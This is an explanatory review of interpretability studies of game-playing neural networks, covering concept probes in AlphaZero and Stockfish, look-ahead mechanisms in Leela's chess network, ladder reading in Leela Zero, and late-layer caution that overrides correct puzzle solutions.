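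Finally, the network may keep the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract. McGrath and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the possibility that the network discards intermediate results.

A second analysis helps a little in explaining the decline with depth. The researchers predicted AlphaZero's value directly from Stockfish 8's terms, using v ≈ tanh(w·c + b), where c now lists the terms for a position. Material strongly predicted the value, while imbalance had a weight of almost zero. For imbalance, the decline therefore fits the idea that AlphaZero's value depends little on it directly. For material, the decline can't mean that the network doesn't use it, so the network must value material differently or store it in a different way.

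### Errors that cluster around queens

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 test positions, from the probe for Stockfish 8's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish 8 did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

The probe's output differs most from Stockfish 8's evaluation, which it was trained to reproduce, halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take back. A *static* evaluation, which scores the board as it stands, puts White roughly nine pawns behind, but material will be level after the next move. The probe apparently fails here because the network's activations already reflect the coming capture.

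Stockfish 8 does not misjudge such positions in actual play because its search follows an exchange to the end before applying the evaluation. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to look ahead a little itself. The network judged these positions better than its reference did, but the reference was only Stockfish's evaluation, without the search. With search, Stockfish 8 would have agreed with the network on most of the positions where the two differed.

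The example was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers tried, and they did not tune the cutoff, so it was not hand-picked. However, the cluster could arise even if the activations contained nothing about the capture. An imperfect probe tends to pull extreme scores towards the average, so its largest errors will fall on positions with extreme scores. In games between good players, a position where one side is a queen behind is often halfway through an exchange, since the losing player would otherwise have resigned.

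The preprint's two-dimensional map of the activations gives a partial answer to this. Positions with large errors lie close together on the map, while many other groups of positions with extreme scores contain no large errors. A direct test would compare positions with the same Stockfish 8 score, some where White can recapture the queen and some where the queen is permanently lost. If the activations encode the capture, the large errors should appear only in the first group.

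### Separating the explanations

If scores fall in the late layers because the probe is too simple, a more flexible probe should recover them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues ran a similar test in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, using positions that human experts had labelled with six concepts, such as centre control. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All three kinds of probe showed the decline, including a small neural network that can detect nonlinear patterns.

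The evidence does not fully support Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". On ordinary chess positions, the neural probe scored only 57–67%, compared with 77–86% for the best linear method. Since the neural probe is the more flexible of the two, it probably did worse because it had too few training examples. Its failure in the late layers therefore does not show that the information is absent or nonlinear. Even a perfect probe could not distinguish an alien concept from an ordinary one that the network had finished using.

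Breaking a concept into parts is more informative than testing it whole. Stockfish 8's threats term combines facts about the board, namely whether certain threats exist, with a judgement of how much each threat is worth. AlphaZero's activations predicted well whether a queen can be captured and whether mate is threatened, so the network does compute threats. The remaining mismatch arises either because the network weighs threats differently from Stockfish or because it stores the information in a form that the sparse probe handles badly.

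Editing the activations that encode a concept would show whether the network uses it. Editing the board instead is difficult because chess concepts are entangled, so changing one often changes another. In an example from the preprint, a queen shields its own king from attack. If an experimenter moves the queen out of danger, the king is in check, and any change in the network's output could come from the queen's safety or from the check.

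None of these tests shows whether the network's evaluation is better than the formula's. To find out, a researcher has to compare both with a stronger reference, such as a modern engine searching deeply, on positions where they disagree.

### Stockfish's own network

Some versions of Stockfish can run with either a handwritten evaluation or a small neural network, which makes the comparison cleaner. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied one of these, version 14.1, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. The network made the engine about 80 Elo points stronger when the Stockfish developers introduced it, so the handwritten evaluation, which serves as the reference here, is known to be the weaker of the two.

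Pálsson and Björnsson evaluated 100,000 positions both ways. The best weighted sum of the handwritten terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's scores. They also computed each term's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the explained variation over all combinations of the other terms. Material came first for both evaluations, at 0.41 for the network and 0.57 for the handwritten one. King safety fell from 0.086 to 0.019. (The network's contributions add up to about 0.75, which is hard to square with "less than half", so the ranking is safer to rely on than the sizes.)

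Probes gave similar results. All the terms were easier to read after the network's first hidden layer than from its input, but king safety and threats matched poorly. To find out why, the researchers looked at positions where the network and the handwritten evaluation favoured opposite sides. They judged the network better at recognising forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handwritten evaluation often exaggerated the danger of an immediate rook or queen attack on the king. The network therefore seems to measure king safety better than the handwritten evaluation does.

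This is good evidence that a network's concept can match the engine's poorly because the network's is better, though it relies on the researchers' inspection of selected positions. The finding is also relevant to the queen captures. Pálsson and Björnsson read McGrath and colleagues as attributing AlphaZero's tactical ability to learning moves and values together, but Stockfish's network detects threats even though it learns only to evaluate positions.

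### Checking a network's features against rules

A probe starts from a concept and searches the network for it, so it finds only what the researchers thought to label. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead started from the network's internal activity and looked for concepts that matched it. They trained substitutes for the components of a Leela network. Each substitute imitates its component with a large collection of *sparse features*, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed its meaning, and wrote a rule that a program could check.

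*Precision* is the share of a feature's activations that satisfy the rule. *Recall* is the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the feature is active. Lin and colleagues counted a feature as active on a square if its activation exceeded 10% of its maximum, and based the figures on up to 1,000 activations per feature.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
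| Opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square that one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Square that an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Most of these rules have an advantage over Stockfish 8's terms, because whether a queen threatens mate in one does not depend on anybody's judgement. That matters more as the networks improve. According to Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, a newer network design added over 100 Elo points to Leela and led to victories over Stockfish in major computer tournaments. A rule about mate in one stays correct however strong the network becomes. (The last rule in the table is a different case, since it compares the feature with the network's own output.)

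Recall can be low even when the proposed meaning is roughly right. In *feature splitting*, several features divide up a concept that the rule treats as one. For example, one feature might respond to mating threats along diagonals and another to threats along files. Each would be precise but would miss the other's cases. Lin and colleagues also mention *absorption*, a related problem in which a more specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Weak activations on irrelevant squares count as errors, which lowers precision.

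But recall would also be low if the guess were wrong and the feature responded to something narrower that happens to satisfy the rule. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the missing features and show that together they cover the concept. High precision is also weaker evidence when a rule is easy to satisfy. One feature was active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, with 100% precision and 8.6% recall. Half the board satisfies that rule, and the feature was inactive on most of those squares, so the rule can hardly be all that the feature represents.

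In addition to using the rules, Lin and colleagues changed features and measured the effect on Leela's moves, including in a position where it failed to prefer a mate in one.

### What a model retains when it imitates weak players

AlphaZero's network played better than the reference's formula. When a network instead makes poor moves, the natural conclusion is that it lacks the relevant concepts. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion on Maia-2, a chess transformer that predicts which move a human of a given rating would play. They could keep the position and weights fixed and vary the rating in 11 steps, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

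The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the engine's best move at some higher one. They wrote rules for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, and trained probes to detect them at every rating. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings, and probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. When Maia-2 imitates a weak player and leaves a piece undefended, probes can still detect the threat to that piece in its activations.

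Information that can be read from a network might still be useless for choosing moves. To test this, Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only its last layer, which turns the final activations into moves. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the retrained network chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4%. The figure was still 80.0% when the retraining used only activations from the highest rating, so the new layer did not need to learn anything specific to the weak player's activations.

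In another experiment, amplifying sparse features associated with the relevant concept, without changing the weights, raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. This hardly changed the accuracy of the probes.

A layer retrained on one concept did worse than the original network on positions involving other concepts, at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept. The result may also mean that each layer learned little more than how to respond to one known problem, since it was trained on positions where the best move deals with that problem. The activations at low ratings must contain enough information to find that response, but they need not contain a strong player's general method of choosing moves.

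The experiment does not locate the cause of the weak play either. Maia-2 receives the rating in every transformer block but not in its last layer, so the retraining repaired the moves in a layer where the original network does not introduce the difference. The stable probe results also cover only concepts that a program can label from the current board. Jiao and colleagues leave plans that span several moves to future work, because labeling them would require considering possible continuations.

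## Detecting look-ahead with a known best line of play

Each chess puzzle on Lichess includes its principal variation, so researchers know both the best move and the moves that should follow it. Jenner and colleagues used these lines to test whether Leela's policy network represents future moves and relies on them when it chooses the current one. They call this *look-ahead*. Their definition of *search* also requires the network to compare several lines, which their published experiments do not test for.

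### Choosing puzzles with a stronger and a weaker reference

The researchers started from 900,000 puzzles with lines of at least three moves. Lichess had generated the puzzles from human games by computer analysis, and at each of the player's turns only one move keeps the advantage. A network can solve many of them without looking ahead, because the right move is also the natural-looking one. To remove these easy puzzles, the researchers used Little Demon 2, a much weaker chess network with 390,000 weights, compared with Leela's 109 million. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

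- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The condition on the reply ensures that the opponent's reply is obvious. If the opponent had two good replies, the third move would depend on which one they chose, and there would be no single move to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all three conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on later results.

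The method therefore depends on two references, one stronger than Leela and one weaker. The puzzle's solution gives the line to look for, so it must be correct. Little Demon 2, the weaker reference, only needs to get the opponent's reply right. It is useful mainly because it misses the player's moves in positions where simple patterns are not enough, which is where look-ahead should matter most. In a post about the project, Jenner reports that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, and that they became cleaner as soon as the team discarded puzzles a weaker network could solve. Jenner also recommends the technique outside chess, since studying a model on inputs that a smaller model gets wrong amounts to studying how it outperforms the smaller one.

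However, pattern recognition may still be enough for Leela to solve a puzzle that Little Demon 2 cannot, because Leela has about 280 times as many weights and can store far more patterns. The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Most of the effects described below are weaker in puzzles without this feature.

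### Altering the positions

Activation patching needs a second position to copy activations from. When the team used a random other puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, so the results did not help to locate anything. They needed a small change to the board that ruins the best move for a reason that is hard to see, and they used the weaker network again to find one.

The procedure measures a network's preference for a move by its *log odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. It has five steps:

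1. Make every possible change of three kinds: add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move some other piece to an empty square. This gives a few hundred legal positions for a typical puzzle.
2. Keep the positions in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
3. Discard those in which Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. (A fall from 10% to 8.3% would be just at the limit.)
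4. Discard those that Leela's value output rates as clearly better for the player, because some other move has probably become very strong, such as the capture of a queen.
5. From the rest, take the position that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

The third step removes changes that spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece would land. In the running puzzle, the chosen change is on h6, which is on the file along which the rook gives mate.

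Leela normally receives the current position and the seven before it, but an altered board has no real history. The researchers therefore trained the network a little further so that it worked equally well without history. The adjusted version matched the original in playing strength, and the attention heads they had already studied seemed to behave as before.

### Disturbing the third move's square

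Leela's output stage scores a move using only the final activations on the piece's starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved. To test this, they copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell.

In the early layers, the altered square necessarily mattered most, because it is the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, because the output stage reads the move from there. In between, the third move's landing square stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, while the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

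A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0. A fall of 1.88 turns it into

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

and a fall of 0.55 turns it into about 37%. The same fall has less effect on the choice of move when the network is more confident. A move that starts at 90% has log odds of 2.20, and after a fall of 1.88 it is still at 58%, so the network would still play it.

The effects behind these averages vary widely between puzzles. In episode *38.3* of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show none even after the filtering. The team could explain away many of these exceptions by examining them individually, though Jenner concedes that this may not convince readers.

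Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply did not have a comparable effect, which is odd if the network is following the line move by move. The researchers offer two possible explanations. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs little information about it. Alternatively, if patching makes the network overlook the opponent's best reply, the first move looks no worse than before, so its probability would not fall.

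### Cutting the connections between squares

In a transformer, *attention heads* carry information between squares, such as information on h4 that affects the choice of a knight move to g6. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that determine how much information flows from every square to every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one connecting the third move's landing square to the first move's.

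The researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. General damage to the network can't easily explain such a large effect from one of about 1.5 million attention weights. But the result depends on the sacrifices, because in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights did more harm than removing the one.

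The researchers also looked for signs that the network works out what the third move would achieve. They found 78 heads whose attention follows the movement of a piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that the rook would then attack. The researchers cut these connections in puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. They kept the connection back to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Cutting the same connections in the heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square instead, had little effect.

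The researchers found similar results when they measured Leela's estimated chance of winning instead of the probability of the move. This is unsurprising because the two outputs share almost the whole network, but it means the third move's square affects more than the ranking of moves.

### Predicting the third move

The probe copies the way an attention head compares two squares. For each square y, it computes a score

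s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first)

where h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y, h_first is the list for the first move's landing square, and the matrices U and V, which the probe learns, shrink each list to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score is the prediction for where the third move lands. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from. The researchers trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest.

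The 92% accuracy mentioned earlier is for predicting the third move's landing square after layer 12. The probe reached only 15% on an untrained network, but the trained network might still compute only facts such as which squares a rook can reach safely, with the probe working out the third move from them. Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret.

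Editing the activations along the direction found by a probe would be a stronger test. Such edits made the Othello network predict moves that were legal on the edited board, but nothing comparable has worked in Leela. According to Jenner, subtracting the probe's direction often harms performance, but so do random changes of the same size, and the team has no result in which adding a direction makes Leela switch to a different, predictable move. The case for look-ahead therefore rests on the probe together with the interventions. The probe clearly concerns future moves, but it doesn't show whether Leela uses them. The interventions show that Leela uses the activations they change, though it takes some interpretation to count this as evidence of look-ahead.

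### Positions without a known line

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails, because nobody knows which of the many wrong lines it may have followed. The method therefore can't show whether Leela was looking ahead when it made most of its mistakes. A negative result on a failed puzzle would not mean that the network had stopped looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* partly addresses this problem by repeating the tests on puzzles whose solution appears in a middle layer but not in the output.

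Even in solved puzzles, it is an inference that Leela's own line matches the solution. The filter checks that Leela would play the third move when given the position just before it. Leela processes that position as a separate input, so the check does not show that it had already represented the move two turns earlier. The filter makes the solution a good guess about what to look for, which the experiments then test.

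Chess suits this kind of guess unusually well. Jenner notes that researchers can get the correct reason for a move from engines much stronger than the Leela network, whereas in a realistic case there might be no example where anyone knows for certain why a system acted as it did.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns

In the discussion under Jenner's post, a commenter proposed that Leela recognises multi-move patterns instead of looking ahead. In the running puzzle, it might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions. The move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that works like this also needs information about h4, so patching that square would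 hurt its performance too. On this view, the experiments show that the network has and uses the information, but not how it obtained it.

According to the commenter, look-ahead differs from learned patterns in how it handles unfamiliar positions. Look-ahead is a general procedure that predicts moves and assesses the resulting positions, so it should find that a bishop can block the mate even if no game in the training data contained that defence. A network that had only learned patterns would miss it.

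Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between memorising positions and learning very general algorithms. A network could learn the pattern for exactly these squares. It could also learn it for the mirror image, or learn the more general fact that the h7 pawn cannot really protect g6, which would apply to captures by other pieces. Jenner would place Leela somewhere in the middle of this range. The best evidence against pure memorisation is that the same attention heads do similar work across a wide range of positions.

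That evidence is not conclusive, because the commenter had already granted that patterns can build on general components, such as one that computes which squares a piece can reach. The commenter suggested a sharper test, which was to train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but to remove one tactical theme from the mate-prediction examples only. A network that looks ahead could still predict mates with that theme by following its own moves to the end. Jenner expected the result to depend on how broad the theme was and how much of the network the two tasks shared. If the theme were narrow and the network largely shared, the prediction might succeed without any look-ahead in the commenter's sense, so the result would be hard to interpret.

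The commenter later tested Leela's behaviour on chess problems by human composers, which look quite different from positions in ordinary games. Leela chose the winning move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems that had only one. If it had found these moves by calculating the mate, it should have solved short mates more easily than long ones, and its estimated chance of winning should have jumped when it found the solution. Instead, Leela solved the longer mates more often, and its estimate was around 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it did not. The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but allowed that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

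Jenner answered that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which finds the first move because it looks natural, without computing why it wins. Discarding the problems that a weaker network also gets right should remove these lucky successes. The commenter had considered this filter but feared others would object that it selects exactly the problems on which networks of this type do badly.

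The two sets of results are compatible. The composed problems indicate that Leela often picks a winning move without recognising that it wins, and the interventions indicate that the third move's square influences the choice in a selected 2.5% of puzzles. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and reports that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. Researchers still disagree about how general the mechanism is, and no experiment so far has varied the training data to find out.

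### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The study sorts puzzles by the squares where successive moves land, giving each new square the next number. The running example is labeled 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

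Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. Cruz proposes that, in general, a future move matters most when the two moves before it share a square, less when all three squares differ, and least when the move captures on the square where the opponent has just landed. The same ordering holds for the third move and, less reliably, for the seventh. The head that connects the third move's square to the first also carries information from the fifth and, weakly, the seventh. This suggests a shared procedure, since one rule would be less likely to recur at different distances if each tactical pattern had its own mechanism. In some puzzles, such as 12334, the head does not behave as the rule predicts.

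The evidence weakens with distance. A probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead. (This data set had only about 2,200 puzzles, and Cruz had to loosen the filter to get that many, allowing the weaker network to give the first move up to 20%.)

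As in the original study, patching the squares of the opponent's moves had no significant direct effect, yet probes predicted those squares with high accuracy. Leela evidently has information about the opponent's replies, but the patching experiments do not show how it uses that information.

The importance of individual heads also varied with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered mainly in puzzles of type 112, and more so when the line ended in mate. Another head in the same layer was more active in puzzles without mate. In types 122 and 123, no single head mattered much. Describing Leela as having one look-ahead mechanism may therefore be misleading.

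Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. The test required puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and a high probability to one continuation after each. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to land on four different squares, and neither line could involve an early mate. Only 609 of Lichess's roughly 4 million puzzles qualified.

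Patching the third move's square in either line often made the first move of the other line more likely. So Leela processes both lines and uses information about the later moves of each, which is more than the original experiments had shown. The result is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Anything that makes one line less attractive automatically raises the probability of the other's first move, even if the network evaluates the two lines entirely separately. Cruz's work on the attention head fits separate evaluation, since the head moved information within each line and hardly at all between them. The published comparisons also used small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, and in at least half of the puzzles Leela noticeably preferred one of the two first moves from the start.

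Jenner described a related test to Filan. In a few hand-made positions, two different first moves led to mate. Disturbing one of them left Leela's estimated chance of winning high, but disturbing both made it fall sharply, by more than the two separate effects combined. This is the expected result if the network judges a position by its best available line. The team never published the result because they could not find enough such positions automatically.

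Cruz does not claim to have resolved the earlier dispute, and says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Ladders in Go

In the board game Go, a forced line called a *ladder* can be much longer than a chess combination, and its result is easy to check. The attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one, and the attacker threatens again, so the stones form a staircase across the board. At the edge the defender runs out of room and loses the stones, unless another of the defender's stones, called a *ladder breaker*, already stands in the path. A simple program can play out the moves to determine who wins. Many strong Go programs, including the original AlphaGo, rely on such a program because their networks handle ladders poorly.

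*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied Leela Zero, a Go program that receives no such help. Its network has 40 layers, each with 256 *channels*, which are grids holding one number for every point on the board. Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a breaker was present. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (geometric means). It therefore handled these ladders correctly, and Du used patching to find out how.

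Du copied a single channel, number 118, from the board with a breaker to the board without one. Doing this in only the first five layers was enough to produce 79.9% of the difference in log probability. By the figures above, this would lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7% of the difference.

In this type of network, information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction. On one of Du's boards, the breaker was far enough away that its influence needed at least four layers to reach the ladder, and the network reached its judgement almost as soon as that was possible. This leaves little room for playing out the moves one after another. Some channels looked as if they were tracing the ladder across the board, but Du's tests found that they had no causal role in the judgement. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads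 ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally.

Two further findings support this. Channel 118 responded in nearly the same way after Du removed the ladder by moving a stone, so it seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, regardless of the rest of the position. The network also has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run. A general procedure for playing out forced moves would not need this separation, because the rules of Go treat all four directions identically.

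The contrast between Go and chess shows why a known line is only a starting point. In Leela's chess puzzles, disturbing the squares of the known line changes the move. In Go, an explanation that followed the ladder stone by stone would be correct about the game but unfaithful to Leela Zero's reasoning. If Du had stopped at the channels that seemed to trace the ladder, the known sequence would have supported the wrong account.

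Du's result covers only simple ladders, however. When the breaker is a single stone in the path, checking for that stone gives the right answer without any calculation. Breakers can be far more complicated, and the 50 pairs of boards do not show how Leela Zero handles those. The origin of the signal in channel 118 is also unclear. Du traced it to 154 combinations of layer and channel, which together reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

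## Locating where a network drops a correct solution

Even when Leela fails a puzzle, the correct move is known, so researchers can check whether any intermediate layer ranked it first. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that this often happens, but that the move loses its top rank before the output. In a 2026 revision titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they argue that Leela finds these solutions by looking ahead and then overrides them with a learned preference for safe moves.

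### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens must be adjusted for Leela. In most language models, each layer adds its result to the running activations without otherwise changing them, so the output stage can be applied to them at any depth. Leela's network also rescales the activations after every addition, and its output stage is trained on activations that have gone through all of the additions and rescalings.

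The ordinary lens amounts to deleting everything the later layers would have added. Sandmann and colleagues do the same in Leela but keep the later rescaling steps, recomputed for the shortened network, and then pass the activations of all 64 squares to the normal output stage. They leave out the learned constants that the rescaling steps also add. Keeping these would change the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Other researchers train a separate decoder for each layer, but that training rewards agreement with the final output, and Sandmann and colleagues are studying where earlier layers disagree with it.

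This gives a complete chess player for every layer. In a tournament between them, strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 993 at layer 5, then only to 1,117 by layer 11. The last three layers (12 to 14, counting from 0) raised it to 1,356, 1,670 and 2,268, and contributed about 60% of the total gain. The jump begins at layer 12, which contains the attention head that, according to Jenner and colleagues, carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

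Strength rises steadily across layers, but the ranking of moves in individual positions changes a lot. In early layers, this ranking is negatively correlated with the final one, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In the GPT-2 language models, by contrast, the ranking of possible next words approaches the final one almost linearly.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched the Lichess puzzles with much the same filter as the original look-ahead study, except that Leela had to find only the player's later moves, not the first. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 solved ones. Forgetting also occurred in every other Leela network they tried.

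In one of the forgotten puzzles, Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force mate, while every other move leaves Black more than four pawns behind. The capture has a probability of 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output, where retreating the queen to c8 ranks higher.

The correct capture already leads at layer 0, with 45.7%, but this is weak evidence that the network found the solution and later dropped it. That layer gives 98% of its probability to four queen captures, three of which lose, so it seems to favour captures in general and to rank the right one first by chance. Layer 12 is stronger evidence because it gives the other three captures less than 6% between them.

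Correct answers by luck, like the one at layer 0, could be common. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that favours such moves will often be right. A puzzle also needs only one of 14 intermediate layers to get it right to count as forgotten. Lens readings are also not outputs of the complete network.

### Look-ahead or a lucky hit

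If the middle layers find these solutions by looking ahead, the methods of the previous section should give similar results on forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three. Patching the squares of the later moves again had an outsized effect on the correct move, even though the network does not play it. Zeroing the single attention weight from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the f1 example, it cut the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Of the four other heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, two behaved similarly and two had no visible effect.

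Probes predicted the third move of forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Some of this gap may be because the forgotten puzzles are harder to predict, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on them.

These results show that information about later moves is present and affects the probability of the right move. They don't show that look-ahead put the move on top in the first place. Two further tests address this:

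- The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. This held for 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, where chance alone would give about 5%.
- They then took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13, and cut the one attention weight. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them. It did so in 9.8% when they cut all the other weights in the head, and in 5.8% when they cut only the strongest of the others.

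The controls have an effect because the right move is often only narrowly ahead at that point, with a median probability of 39%. A second head partly backs up the first, and cutting both connections raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the matching control.

Chance can't easily explain a difference of that size, so the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead in a substantial minority of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues reasonably treat the figures as lower bounds, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes, but this leaves open whether the remaining puzzles involve look-ahead. The cutting test covers only the 3,781 of 8,648 puzzles (44%) in which the right move still led at layer 13. In the others the move lost its lead earlier, and some of those leads may have arisen only because a layer favoured a capture.

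The late layers remove bad forcing moves as well as good ones. In one solved puzzle, the leading move at layer 9, with 49.0%, is a queen check on g1 that loses the queen. In the output, that check has 0.3% and the winning knight sacrifice has 87.5%. It would help to know how often wrong captures and checks lead in a middle layer before the later layers drop them. On balance the late layers help, since reading the move from layer 13 would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones.

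### A late shift towards safe moves

In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. To find out whether this reflects a general preference, Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer's choice of moves would do to Stockfish 8's handwritten terms, which earlier work had used as targets for probes. For a concept c, a position s and a layer ℓ, the expected change is

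Δc(ℓ) = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · (c(sₘ) − c(s))

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and sₘ is the position after that move. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that makes its own king 10 centipawns safer and 30% to one that makes it 20 centipawns less safe. The expected change in king safety is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 centipawn. Unlike a probe, this measures which concepts a layer's moves promote, whether or not its activations represent them.

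The researchers averaged the result over 10,000 positions from games between computer programs. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opposing king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The average covers ordinary positions and only one move ahead, so it doesn't show that this shift towards caution causes the failures on puzzles.

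To test that, they *steered* the network, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations:

h′ = h + α · H · v

Here h is the list of activations on a square, H is the average magnitude of such lists at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The vector v has length 1 and points in the direction that most increases the final layer's Δc, averaged over positions from ordinary games. The researchers never used puzzle solutions to compute it. For each concept, they tried 12 strengths at every layer on a general collection of 10,000 puzzles.

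The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129 that the network had solved before. Because one of the many settings could do well by luck, the researchers also repeatedly chose the setting on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half. The result was almost the same, 92.4%. They also tuned the strength of 50 random directions in the same way, and these helped much less. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, they removed 53 that overlapped with the general collection, and the chosen setting recovered 71.7% of the rest.

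This is good evidence that the direction matters and that less caution helps on these puzzles, but weaker evidence that the steering uncovers solutions the network had already found. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general collection that *no* layer had solved, where there was no leading solution to restore. By these percentages, a little under half of the 519 gains came from such puzzles. Puzzles are also a favourable test for bolder play, because the winning move is so often a sacrifice or a forcing line. Positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would be a harder test.

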